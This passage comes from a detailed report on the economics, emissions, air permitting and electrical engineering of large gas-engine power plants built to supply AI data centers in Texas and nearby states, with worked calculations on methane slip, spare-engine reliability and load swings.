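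If no data center wants the power, the owner can sell it to the grid. Conduit could spread engines from a failed project across many small sites like those it already has in the Texas oil fields, with about three Ecomax 33 units at each. A developer with 120 engines in one place needs a large grid connection to sell that much power, and it may have chosen on-site power to avoid needing one.

Selling to the grid probably wouldn't recover the full cost. Suppose a plant costs $2,000 per kW and its owner needs to earn 10% of that each year, or $200 per kW. If it runs for 4,000 hours a year, it has to earn this much on top of fuel and maintenance:

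$200 ÷ 4,000 hours = $0.05 per kWh, or $50 per MWh

Texas wholesale power prices have often averaged only $30 to $40 per MWh over a year, and the owner has to buy gas out of that. Prices are much higher during shortages, and engines that start within minutes are well suited to selling power then. Once the owner has paid for the engines, it makes sense to run them whenever the price covers fuel and maintenance, even if the owner never earns back the whole investment.

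All these options work best when only a few projects fail. When engines are scarce, AB, its customers and their lenders can expect to recover much of their value. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, many developers would try to sell engines at once, and would find few buyers and lower prices. Something similar happened after the gas plant boom of the early 2000s, when developers were left with turbines they no longer needed, some of which sat in storage for years. Lenders who count the engines' resale value as security therefore take some of the same risk as the data center's investors.

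## Fuel use, emissions and air permits

At full output, 2 GW of Jenbacher J620 engines would burn about 0.4 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day and release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. The actual totals will probably be about a third lower, because some engines will be spares and data centers rarely draw their maximum power.

### Gas and carbon dioxide from 2 GW

The calculation assumes the engines are 43% efficient, because Jenbacher's 5% fuel tolerance could lower the J620's best figure of 45.5% to 43.3%.

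American suppliers measure gas energy in British thermal units (Btu), and 1 MWh equals 3.412 million Btu. A cubic foot of gas contains about 920 Btu by the lower heating value, which Jenbacher uses to calculate its engines' efficiencies.

2,000 MW ÷ 0.43 ≈ 4,650 MW of fuel

4,650 MW × 24 hours ≈ 111,600 MWh a day

111,600 MWh × 3.412 million Btu ≈ 381 billion Btu a day

381 billion Btu ÷ 920 Btu ≈ 414 million cubic feet a day

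Burning a cubic foot of gas releases about 54 grams of CO2:

414 million cubic feet × 365 days × 0.054 kg ≈ 8.2 million tonnes a year

The engines would burn gas equal to about 1.7% of the Permian Basin's production. Their CO2 emissions would be a little over 0.5% of the 1,485 million tonnes that the American power industry emitted in 2025, a total given by Day and Chediak (2026) in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*.

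In *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group, assumes that gas engines emit 0.49 short tons of greenhouse gases per MWh. This gives a similar total for 2 GW, 7.8 million tonnes. American permits also use short tons, each about 0.91 tonnes, and "tons" below means short tons.

In practice, with the 25% margin for spares used earlier, 2 GW of engines would serve data centers with a maximum demand of 1.6 GW. If those data centers drew 80% of their maximum on average, the totals would be:

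1,600 MW × 0.8 = 1,280 MW, or 64% of nameplate capacity

414 million cubic feet × 0.64 ≈ 265 million cubic feet a day

8.2 million tonnes × 0.64 ≈ 5.2 million tonnes a year

The 64% is near the bottom of the range Day and Chediak used for on-site gas plants, which runs from an industry average of 60% to a maximum of 100%. Keeping every engine running at part load instead of switching some off would increase fuel use by about 3%.

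By Bird and colleagues' factors, an engine emits about a quarter less CO2 per MWh than a gas turbine running alone and about 14% more than a combined-cycle plant. The best new combined-cycle plants emit even less. The engines would also emit more per MWh than the Texas grid does on average, since the grid gets a lot of its power from wind, solar and nuclear. But that average understates the emissions from supplying a new data center from the grid, because existing gas plants would often run harder to meet the added demand.

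### Methane slip

Some of the gas passes through an engine without burning, a problem called methane slip. Gas gets trapped in narrow gaps around the piston, where the flame can't reach it, and the flame also goes out near the cool cylinder walls. Lean mixtures make this worse because they burn slowly.

Methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same weight of CO2 over 100 years, and more than 80 times as much over 20 years. Each 1% of fuel that escapes therefore adds roughly 10% to an engine's climate impact over 100 years, or nearly 30% over 20 years.

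The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used an average emission rate of 1.25 pounds of methane per million Btu of fuel for four-stroke lean-burn engines. At that rate, about 3% of the gas escapes unburned, though the figure comes from tests of older engines. Where Jenbacher lists the J620's efficiency, it doesn't give a rate for this methane slip. At 3%, AB's 2 GW would release about 87,000 tonnes of methane a year at full output, which would cause as much warming over a century as more than 2 million tonnes of CO2.

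Methane slip could cancel the engines' climate advantage over small turbines, which emit very little unburned methane. Bird and colleagues' fuel figures imply that a turbine running alone burns 18% more gas than an engine. An engine with 2% slip would lose that advantage when warming is measured over 100 years, and one with 0.6% slip would lose it over 20 years. Engines with 3% slip would be worse for the climate than the turbines over either period.

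Operators can reduce slip by adjusting the engine, but Jenbacher warns in *Technical Description Genset JGS 620 GS-N.L* that this can change the exhaust temperature and the amount of nitrogen oxides. The exhaust treatment has to be designed for the adjusted engine.

### Other pollutants and how catalysts remove them

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form when the flame's heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. They irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, form when fuel burns only partly. Formaldehyde is a particular problem for lean-burn engines.

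Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) reduces the engines' NOx emissions. A nozzle sprays urea solution into the hot exhaust, where the urea breaks down into ammonia and a little CO2. The ammonia reacts with NOx on the catalyst's surface to form nitrogen and water. The catalyst has to be hot, typically above about 300 °C, so it works poorly in the first minutes after a cold start. If the system sprays too much urea, unused ammonia escapes and can form fine particles in the air.

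According to the Jenbacher description, the J620 engine produces up to 500 milligrams of NOx per cubic meter of exhaust before treatment, or about 3 pounds per MWh of electricity. At that rate, 2 GW of engines would emit about 25,000 tons a year.

An oxidation catalyst removes most of the carbon monoxide and formaldehyde by reacting them with oxygen left in the exhaust. Both turn into CO2, and the formaldehyde also produces water. But methane molecules are very stable, and the exhaust of a lean-burn engine usually isn't hot enough for the catalyst to break them down. Neither catalyst removes CO2, and they remove few fine particles.

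VoltaGrid's plant for the Stargate Frontier campus in Shackelford County is the closest guide to AB's emissions because it uses Jenbacher engines with SCR, as Conduit Power's Ecomax units will. Its engines average about 4.2 MW each, more than a J620 can produce, so some are probably the larger J624. The table scales the limits in VoltaGrid's application to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) down to 2 GW. It does the same for GW Ranch's turbines, using TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. VoltaGrid's figure for hazardous pollutants, which include formaldehyde, comes from Bird and colleagues.

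| Tons a year | VoltaGrid, 2,582 MW | 2 GW at VoltaGrid's rates | 2 GW at GW Ranch's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 570 | 441 | 740 |
| Carbon monoxide | 918 | 711 | 1,557 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 523 | 405 | 219 |
| Fine particles | 378 | 293 | 259 |
| Hazardous pollutants | 461 | 357 | 42 |
| Greenhouse gases | 10.6 million | 8.2 million | 8.7 million |

The engines emit less NOx and carbon monoxide than the turbines, but more than eight times as much hazardous pollution for the same nameplate capacity. VoltaGrid's NOx limit works out to 0.05 pounds per MWh, so SCR would have to remove about 98% of the NOx from an engine that produces 3 pounds per MWh.

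VoltaGrid's greenhouse gas total seems too low to include methane slip. If 2,582 MW of engines ran all year at the J620's best efficiency, they would emit about 11 million tons of CO2 alone, slightly more than the total in the application. The application may assume fewer running hours, but even a 1% slip would add about a million tons of CO2 equivalent. The row for volatile organic compounds doesn't include the slip either, because the legal definition of these compounds excludes methane.

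### Air permits in Texas

A company needs TCEQ's approval before it starts building a plant that will pollute the air. Hester (2026), in *The Great Power Secession*, describes a ladder of permits:

- A permit by rule covers small, common sources. Data centers often use it for diesel backup generators.
- A standard permit sets the same conditions for every plant of a certain type. A company registers its plant and can get approval within weeks.
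- A case-by-case permit involves a review of the individual plant. A major source must also pass the federal Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) review, which requires the best available pollution controls.

For a gas-engine plant, the PSD threshold is 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant other than greenhouse gases. Compute Law Blog gives a limit of 50 tons of NOx or volatile organic compounds in areas with serious ozone pollution. A plant also needs a federal Title V operating permit if it could emit, in a year, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant, 10 tons of one hazardous pollutant or 25 tons of hazardous pollutants combined.

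AB's five projects average 400 MW each. At VoltaGrid's emission rates, a plant of that size would emit about 88 tons of NOx, 142 tons of carbon monoxide and 71 tons of hazardous pollutants a year. It could therefore avoid PSD review in most of Texas but would need a Title V permit. Diesel generators on the same site could push the total over the PSD threshold if the same company controlled both.

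Without SCR, about six J620s running all year would reach 250 tons of NOx. By cutting these emissions, SCR can help a developer avoid the slower federal review.

TCEQ's *Amended Air Quality Standard Permit for Electric Generating Units* (2007) is the standard permit most likely to suit Ecomax units. It sets NOx limits for each generating unit, and the limits for units of up to 10 MW depend on location. Engines that run more than 300 hours a year may emit up to 0.14 pounds per MWh in East Texas and up to 3.11 pounds in West Texas. An untreated J620 might meet the western limit, but a large plant would still need SCR to stay below the PSD threshold. The permit gives credit for useful heat, so cogeneration could make its limits easier to meet.

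TCEQ introduced another standard permit, specifically for gas engines, in January 2025. The *Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units* (2025) allows at most six engines, each running no more than 400 hours a year, so it suits backup power but not a plant that runs day and night.

Federal engine standards also apply. New gas engines of this size may emit up to 1 gram of NOx per horsepower-hour, or about 3 pounds per MWh, so this limit alone hardly requires SCR. The standard for hazardous pollutants is stricter. At a major source of these pollutants, a new lean-burn engine must either cut its carbon monoxide by 93% or keep formaldehyde in its exhaust to 14 parts per million. The EPA revised its standards for new gas turbines in January 2026, but those standards don't cover piston engines.

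### Speed and the public's role

TCEQ can approve a large engine plant within weeks. Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December 2025 for 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW at a data center outside San Antonio, and TCEQ granted the permit 22 days later, on 14 January, according to Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘Largest Power Project’*. Applicants can pay a surcharge that funds overtime and outside reviewers.

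Bird and colleagues list the estimated hazardous emissions for Misae's permit as 9.82 tons a year, just under the 10-ton threshold for a single pollutant. At VoltaGrid's emission rates, a plant of the same size would emit about 93 tons a year. Misae may have chosen cleaner engines or better catalysts, but only tests of the running engines can confirm such a large difference.

TCEQ doesn't notify neighbors or offer them a hearing when a company registers a plant under a standard permit, because it took public comments when it wrote the permit's general conditions. TCEQ defends this by saying it had already checked the 2007 permit against health standards. It also cited air modeling in which much larger units met those standards.

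Neighbors have more rights under case-by-case permits for large plants. They can read the application, send comments and request a contested case hearing, which resembles a trial. In July 2026, for example, TCEQ was taking comments on ERock's plan for 3,428 small gas engines in Midland County (Oil & Gas Watch, *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project*, 2026).

TCEQ doesn't have to grant the hearing. It denied one to residents of Blue, a town east of Austin, who opposed a 1.2 GW gas plant. "There was essentially zero discussion," their spokesperson, Travis Brown, told Inside Climate News. TCEQ also denied every request to challenge the permits for Fermi America's data center project near Amarillo, according to Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns*.

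### Air permits in Oklahoma

Oklahoma's Department of Environmental Quality decides on air permits. The federal thresholds and engine standards are the same as in Texas, so a 400 MW Ecomax plant with SCR might again avoid PSD review. Oklahoma lets most minor sources get permits without public comment but requires public notice and a comment period for large new ones.

Bird and colleagues list only one Oklahoma gas plant for data centers, a 500 MW project at the Chickasha Industrial Park, southwest of Oklahoma City, due to open in 2028 or 2029. The size and timing would suit one of AB's five projects, but nothing else connects it to AB. Its listed emissions match the standard turbine-plant estimate that Bird and colleagues used when a developer had neither applied for a permit nor announced its equipment.

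### What the GW Ranch permit allows

Pacifico Energy applied for the GW Ranch permit in August 2025 and received it less than six months later. The permit allows the 7.65 GW plant to emit about 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. At that level, the plant would be the largest single source in the United States, ahead of the biggest coal plant, according to Thomas.

Actual emissions will probably be much lower than the permit limit. That limit reflects a plant's "potential to emit", which assumes that the equipment runs as much as the permit allows. But the GW Ranch permit describes a nominal output of 5 GW, so many of the turbines are presumably there to cover breakdowns, maintenance and hot weather.

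Bird and colleagues' factors give a rough range for likely emissions. If the turbines run alone, they emit about 0.66 tons per MWh:

5,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.66 tons ≈ 29 million tons a year

If the data center uses 80% of that power on average, emissions would be about 23 million tons. Solar panels or a later grid connection could reduce them further. The plant will also take years to reach full size. Gabriel Collins, a researcher at Rice University, told Inside Climate News that such projects grow about 100 MW at a time and may never reach full capacity.

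Developers of major sources also have a reason to ask for high limits, because exceeding a limit is illegal and emitting less carries no penalty. A developer trying to stay below a threshold has a reason to ask for low ones. The NOx estimate for one data center's generators in the town of Whitney was 249.1 tons a year, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). More than half of the 38 or more data centers with minor permits in Floodlight's analysis had estimates just below a threshold. Permit figures are therefore likely to overstate the emissions of a plant like GW Ranch, but they may be close to, or below, those of a plant with a minor permit.

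### Permit records for AB's customers

Air permit applications normally name the owner and the site and describe the equipment, so they could show where AB's engines are going. Bird and colleagues' list of 74 data center gas plants, which runs to 30 April 2026, includes none under the names AB, Titus or Conduit.

The listed 1,200 MW Evanston Power Station in Wyoming may involve Conduit's partner Prometheus Hyperscale, which is developing a campus of the same size in that state. The plant's listed emissions are again the standard estimate for a plant with no permit application, so they don't show whether it will use Conduit's engines.

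AB's customers aren't on the list, but that is weak evidence against their projects. About half of the listed plants hadn't applied for permits either, and developers often use the name of a site or a new company. The list also leaves out plants below 100 MW, so one of Conduit's 50 MW blocks wouldn't appear on it. Since Texas can approve an engine plant in weeks, Titus could have applied after April and still started its first engines in mid-2027.

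### Objections from neighbors and environmental groups

The dispute most relevant to AB is in San Antonio, where VoltaGrid is supplying 423 MW of on-site power to two Vantage campuses. In July 2026 environmental groups gave notice of their intent to sue both companies. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026) accuses them of avoiding the strict permits that apply to major pollution sources in an area with unhealthy ozone levels.

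The groups calculate that the campuses could emit about 5,600 tons of NOx and more than 70 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to the Environmental Integrity Project. At the rates in VoltaGrid's Shackelford County application, 423 MW of engines would produce only about 93 tons of NOx, so most of the NOx presumably comes from diesel backup generators. The formaldehyde probably comes mainly from the gas engines. Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026) quotes Vantage's reply that it takes its "environmental responsibilities seriously".

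Critics also object when developers divide a large project among several smaller permits. In Abilene, Crusoe got minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that this could violate federal policy, which treats related phases as one project. Containerized engines could raise the same issue because developers can easily add them in stages. A developer that already plans 400 MW would face less legal risk if it sought one permit for the whole plant.

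Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the Abilene power plant, told Floodlight that nobody informed her of the project until construction was well under way. She tried to sell her house but got no offers. Crusoe said that it takes "quality-of-life concerns seriously" and that its investments have helped pay for fire trucks, schools and roads. It also said the turbines would provide only backup power, although their permits allow continuous use.

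Neighbors have less recourse over noise because TCEQ has no authority over it. Bird and colleagues report that hundreds of residents in Southaven, Mississippi, testified about noise and pollution from dozens of turbines at an xAI data center. The state approved the turbines' permit three weeks later.

The noise from an AB plant would depend on its enclosures and the distance to the nearest homes. Suppose one Ecomax produces 65 decibels at 10 meters. Running 120 of them together adds about 21 decibels, and moving from 10 meters to 1 kilometer away takes off about 40:

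65 + 21 − 40 = 46 decibels

That is quieter than normal conversation but could be noticeable at night in open country. Walls, hills and the air would reduce the noise further. At a home 300 meters away, it would be about 10 decibels louder.

The climate objection is mainly to the combined emissions of many plants. Day and Chediak estimate that 99 proposed on-site gas plants, with 126 GW of capacity, would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year at average running rates. That would raise the American power industry's emissions by about 20%, although many of the plants will never be built. Amazon and Microsoft say their climate goals haven't changed, and Amazon is considering solar power and batteries at GW Ranch. To offset much of the gas plant's emissions, Amazon would have to build far more than the 750 MW of solar that Pacifico planned.

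Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that its members lead in energy efficiency and want to be good stewards of the environment. But the city of San Marcos has banned data centers, and several Texas counties tried to pause construction before giving up after legal threats and other difficulties.

Strict permits also need enforcement. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Floodlight that the agency had resolved only 39 of more than 1,400 enforcement cases in the past year. TCEQ replied that it carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that the low number of enforcement actions reflects high compliance. To comply, AB's customers would have to keep the catalysts on about 600 engines working for years.

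## Running hundreds of engines for an AI data center from 2027

The first engines for Titus and Conduit are due to start in 2027. A data center that draws 400 MW, the average capacity of AB's five projects, needs 120 Ecomax 33 units plus spares. The engines will have to work together as one power station, supplying computers whose demand can fall by half in less than a second.

### How the engines share the load

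The engines produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and generators on the same network have to stay exactly in step. An engine therefore joins the others in four steps:

1. It reaches running speed. The four-pole generator in INNIO's *Jenbacher data center solutions*, a 2019 brochure, has to turn 1,800 times a minute to produce 60 Hz.
2. A regulator matches the generator's voltage to the site's.
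3. A controller adjusts the engine's speed slightly until the peaks of the two voltages line up.
4. A circuit breaker connects the generator. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage the machine.

Magnetic forces then keep the generator in step with the others. Giving its engine more gas makes the generator carry more of the load instead of running faster than the others.

When demand rises, all the engines slow slightly and the frequency falls. A governor on each engine detects this and lets in more gas. Under droop control, the simplest method, each governor raises output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a 4% droop setting, a fall of 2.4 Hz takes an engine from no load to full load, so a fall of 0.24 Hz makes every engine add 10% of its rated output. Identical engines share the load equally without exchanging data, but the frequency stays a little low until a central controller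 corrects it.

Isochronous control brings the frequency back to exactly 60 Hz. Engines that each corrected the frequency independently would work against each other, so their controllers have to compare outputs over a network. *Isochronous Load Sharing Principles for an Islanded System* (Ravikumar, Bosley and colleagues, 2017) describes such a network at a liquefied natural gas plant with eight generators and no grid connection. In one simulation, a steam turbine's controller loses its connection to the network, another generator trips, and the outputs of the plant's two steam turbines drift apart.

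A 400 MW Ecomax site would have about 17 times as many generators as that plant. The 50 MW blocks that AB and Conduit designed could make them easier to run, because a central controller can send one command to a block of 15 engines.

The generators also share the supply of reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain the magnetic fields in motors and transformers. It does no useful work, but the voltage falls if there is too little of it. Each generator's regulator adjusts how much the generator supplies by changing the current in the rotor's electromagnets.

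The controller starts and stops engines as demand changes during the day. To supply 320 MW, for example, it might run 104 engines at 92% of full output. If one trips, each of the others must produce only about 1% more. Running fewer engines closer to full output saves fuel but leaves less spare capacity to meet a sudden rise in demand before another engine can start.

Operators take engines out for maintenance in rotation. One engine typically runs 8,000 to 8,300 hours a year, according to Marshall, Wray-Summerson and Barran's *Engineering Data-Center Reliability with Prime-Running Gas Engines*, an article from the Jenbacher distributor Clarke Energy. At that rate, an average of 7 to 12 of 136 engines would be off at any time. Engines that enter service together come due for overhaul together, so operators have to stagger their running hours in advance.

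Unplanned stops will be routine too. *Multi-scale digital twins & AI analytics for lifecycle insights* (Whittaker, Brighenti and colleagues, 2025), an INNIO conference paper, describes a typical group of engines that ran about 600 hours between failures and took 5.4 hours to repair. At that rate, a site running 120 engines would have a failure about every five hours.

### How many spares a 400 MW site needs

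Suppose that each engine is available 95% of the time and that engines fail independently. The binomial formula then gives the chance that fewer than 120 of *n* installed engines are available:

P(shortfall) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k), for k from 0 to 119

Here *k* is the number of available engines, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* engines from *n*. With no spares, all 120 engines have to work, and the chance of that is 0.95^120, or 0.2%.

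| Engines installed | Spares | Chance of falling short | Expected hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 99.8% | 8,741 |
| 132 | 12 | 1.5% | 134 |
| 136 | 16 | 0.05% | 4 |

The last four engines would cost about $27 million at $2,000 per kW, which adds roughly $1 to the cost of each MWh. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that raising a data center's uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about $200 per MWh in computing, and that each further "nine" (99.9%, then 99.99%) is worth about a tenth as much as the one before. By that estimate, the uptime gained from the four engines is worth much more than they cost.

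If AB's 2 GW is nameplate capacity, an average site has only 120 engines in total. They could supply about 350 MW, rather than 400 MW, and would fall short of that load for three hours a year.

The result depends heavily on the 95% availability figure. At 98% availability, a site with 132 engines falls short for less than two minutes a year. At 90%, even a site with 136 engines falls short about a fifth of the time. A new plant could start out at 90%, and established ones aren't always better. Utility Dive reported that the forced outage rate at conventional American power plants reached 9.2% in 2025.

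Marshall and colleagues assume each engine is available 97.5% to 98.5% of the time, but their own 8,000 to 8,300 running hours are only 91% to 95% of a year. The figures agree only if each engine also spends a few hundred hours ready but idle. Marshall and colleagues also argue that one spare for every 16 engines comfortably provides 99.9% availability. With each engine available 98% of the time, the binomial formula gives 95.5%. The formula treats planned maintenance as if it happened at random, so careful scheduling would improve on that figure, but the improvement would have to be large to reach 99.9%. Their design with four spares reaches about 99.996% by the same formula.

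### Why a gas failure defeats the calculation

The binomial formula assumes that engines fail independently. But a loss of gas stops all 136 engines at once, and installing 150 or 200 would not prevent that.

A winter storm in February 2021 cut Texas gas production by almost half, two years after INNIO advertised "unlimited stable fuel supply even in emergency situations" as an advantage of its engines. Wells and pipes froze, and power cuts stopped equipment that processes and moves gas, which left even less fuel for power stations. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days.

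Texas has since required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather, which should make a repeat less likely. But if a site lost its gas for three days once every ten years, the outages would average 7.2 hours a year, more than the 4 hours from independent failures of 136 engines. Total availability would be about 99.87%, and adding spare engines could not raise it above 99.92%.

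Backup for a failure this long is expensive. Supplying 400 MW for three days would take roughly 300 tanker trucks of liquefied natural gas. A four-hour battery would run out on the first day. Diesel generators could carry the load, but installing enough of them would amount to building a second power plant.

A grid connection helps with most failures. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that some projects plan for 99% or 99.9% uptime in island mode and expect 99.9% or 99.99% once they join the grid. But in a storm like the one in 2021, the grid could run short at the same time as the engines and for the same reason.

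Many engines can also stop together because of a software error, a fault in shared switchgear or a defect in a part they all use. Whittaker and colleagues describe a move toward independent chains of supply, which limit how far one fault can spread. If a site were built in 50 MW blocks, each could have its own controls and transformers, though all the blocks might still depend on one pipeline.

### Why AI training makes demand swing

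Thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, work together to train an AI model. They all calculate, pause to exchange results, and start again, and their power use drops during each pause. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power use of Nvidia's H100 chip drops by about 80% almost instantly. The paper estimates that a job with 50,000 GPUs could go from 35 MW to 7 MW. In the power record used for its tests, the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds. Demand can also fall when a job saves its progress, restarts or crashes.

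Utilities can see these swings from outside the data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Dominion, which supplies many data centers in Virginia, recorded demand rising and falling about once every 2.5 seconds and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. A Texas reliability official quoted in *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) compared AI data centers to steel mills, with "very fast, very large ramps".

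A data center's total power demand swings less than that of its chips, because cooling and other equipment run more steadily. Dave Bell, a vice president at VoltaGrid, said in Microgrid Knowledge's *MGK 2026* (2026) that the computing load varies by 60% to 70%. The variation may be much smaller at other sites, especially those that mostly run models for users instead of training them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that nearly all simulation studies of these swings use synthetic load patterns or patterns derived from computer activity, not electrical measurements of a whole site.

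A 60% swing at a 400 MW site would be 240 MW, the output of 72 Ecomax 33 units. Gas engines can change their output by 100% or more per minute, compared with 10% to 15% for gas turbines, according to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026). At 100% per minute, the engines would still need 36 seconds to follow a 240 MW change that the computers can make in a fraction of a second.

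*Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulated how large a sudden load change one islanded diesel generator could tolerate while keeping the frequency within 1% of 60 Hz and limiting how fast it changed. A 2.5 MVA machine could tolerate 192 to 381 kW, or 8% to 15% of its rating, depending on its inertia and governor settings. The limit fell by more than a quarter when a second change quickly followed in the opposite direction, as in a pause and restart, because the governor was still responding to the first.

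The same percentages would allow a sudden change of only about 30 to 60 MW at a 400 MW site. Gas engines probably wouldn't do better than diesels, since their turbochargers need time to supply more of the fuel mixture. Looser frequency limits would allow larger changes. INNIO advertises load steps of 25% for its fast-start J620, but with a frequency tolerance of 5%.

Repeated swings can be worse than single ones. Siemens Energy's *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025) warns that swings of 0.5 to 2 cycles a second can match a generator's natural frequency and grow by up to 50%. The swings Dominion recorded were just below that range, at 0.4 cycles a second.

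### Batteries, flywheels and smoother computing

The main remedies work on different timescales, so a site may need more than one.

| Remedy | Response | How long it can cover a large change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery storage | About 0.1 seconds | Minutes to hours | Needs a high power rating and suitable controls |
| Synchronous condensers with flywheels | Immediate | Usually less than a second | Cannot replace power for long |
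| Smoothing by the computers | Immediate if built into the hardware, up to about a second if software has to react | Depends on the method | Can waste energy, and the tenant controls it |

Titus and Conduit both plan to use batteries. Ghosh and colleagues simulated an islanded 300 MW data center with gas turbines alone, and the frequency reached 61.5 Hz. Two extra turbines reduced the frequency swings but didn't solve the problem. With four turbines and a 200 MVA battery and solar system, the frequency held steady while demand moved between 200 and 300 MW.

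That battery system used grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves, so they absorb load changes immediately. Large swings remained with grid-following inverters, which copy the frequency that other machines set. Titus Low Carbon Ventures and Conduit Power didn't specify in their announcements which type they will use. Engines respond faster than turbines, so an engine plant might need less battery power than the simulated site, but the choice of inverter will still matter.

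Smoothing takes a lot of power but little energy. If demand falls by 240 MW and the engines take 36 seconds to catch up, the battery has to absorb only 1.2 MWh:

½ × 240 MW × 36 s ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.2 MWh

One modern battery container can hold several times that much energy, but it can absorb only a small fraction of 240 MW. The site would need 192 containers at 1.25 MW each, the rating Newkirk and colleagues use for their four-hour batteries. Batteries built for shorter bursts at higher power could absorb the 240 MW with fewer containers.

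VoltaGrid chose synchronous condensers instead. A synchronous condenser is a large spinning machine like a generator, but with no engine driving it. When demand jumps, it slows slightly and releases some of its kinetic energy, and adding a flywheel increases how much it can release. The condenser also supplies reactive power and the burst of current that protective equipment needs to detect a short circuit. ABB, a Swiss company unrelated to AB, supplied VoltaGrid with 27 condensers in the orders described in ABB (2025) and announced another 35 in ABB (2026).

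Spread over the 3.8 GW of engines VoltaGrid has ordered from INNIO, 62 condensers would mean about seven for a 400 MW site. ABB doesn't give their stored energy in either announcement. Suppose that the seven condensers and the engines' own moving parts hold 4,000 megajoules (MJ) in total. Stored energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% change in frequency releases or absorbs about 2% of it, or 80 MJ. A sudden change of 240 MW would use that up quickly:

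80 MJ ÷ 240 MW ≈ 0.33 seconds

The condensers handle a regular cycle much better. If demand moves 120 MW above and below its average every 2.5 seconds, they have to absorb and return 150 MJ each cycle while the engines supply the average. They can store 160 MJ between 59.4 and 60.6 Hz, which would be just enough.

Operators can also make the computers use power more evenly. Software can give GPUs useless calculations during pauses, or limit how fast their power changes. If GPUs spend 10% of the time paused at 20% power, filling every pause would raise their electricity use by about 9%. Nvidia has added capacitors to its newer GB300 racks, but Jensen and colleagues note that these cover only dips of up to 60 milliseconds. Their design, EasyRider, so far a 10 kW prototype, uses a filter and a battery at each rack to spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more without useless calculations.

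A power developer can't count on this smoothing unless the tenant agrees to it by contract. The smoothing would still be useful if the site later joined the grid, since some utilities limit such swings. Southern Company, which operates in the Southeast, allows swings of no more than 10 MW at the frequency Dominion recorded.

### Does VoltaGrid's system need no batteries?

VoltaGrid's chief executive, Nathan Ough, is quoted in Microgrid Knowledge's *Going Deeper to Speed AI Power Faster* as saying that the company's system with INNIO "eliminates the need for batteries". This is plausible if he meant large site batteries for smoothing power swings during ordinary training cycles, because the calculation above suggests that enough flywheels could do this, and engines can follow slower changes.

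It is less convincing for a sudden, lasting change, such as a crash that stops a whole training job. The flywheels would hold the frequency within 1% for only a fraction of a second. The engines would have to survive a larger rise in frequency, which they may well be able to do, or the computers would have to reduce their power more gradually. Bell said VoltaGrid designed its system with GPU makers and large cloud companies, so the design may depend partly on how the computers behave.

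In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, doubling a generator's inertia raised the largest safe load step by only about 20%, from 257 to 310 kW. Flywheels can add far more inertia than that, but better governor settings had a similar or larger effect in the simulation and would cost much less.

Data centers will still have their own batteries. Most have uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running through brief interruptions. ABB, which makes the condensers, describes batteries as complementary to them in *Synchronous Condenser Package Solution*, with batteries providing fast active power and condensers providing inertia and voltage support.

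The best test will be OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start operating very soon with more than 500 Jenbacher engines. Measurements of its electrical frequency during large training runs would show much more than the announcements do.

### What the electricity costs

The cost per MWh depends mostly on the price of the plant and the price of gas. These estimates are for a data center with a maximum demand of 400 MW that draws 320 MW on average, or about 2.8 million MWh a year. They assume the owner needs to earn 10% of the plant's cost each year.

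The lower estimate uses 136 engines at $2,000 per kW, $100 million of batteries, gas at $3 per million Btu and maintenance at $12 per MWh. The higher one uses gas at $5, maintenance at $18, and Holbrook and colleagues' figure of about $5 billion for a plant that supports 1 GW of computers in island mode. At that rate, the site's plant costs about $1.67 billion if computers make up 333 MW of the site's maximum demand.

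| Cost per MWh | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for 120 engines | $29 | $59 for the whole plant |
| Capital for 16 spare engines | $4 | Included above |
| Batteries | $4 | Included above |
| Fuel | $26 | $44 |
| Maintenance | $12 | $18 |
| Total | About $75 | About $120 |

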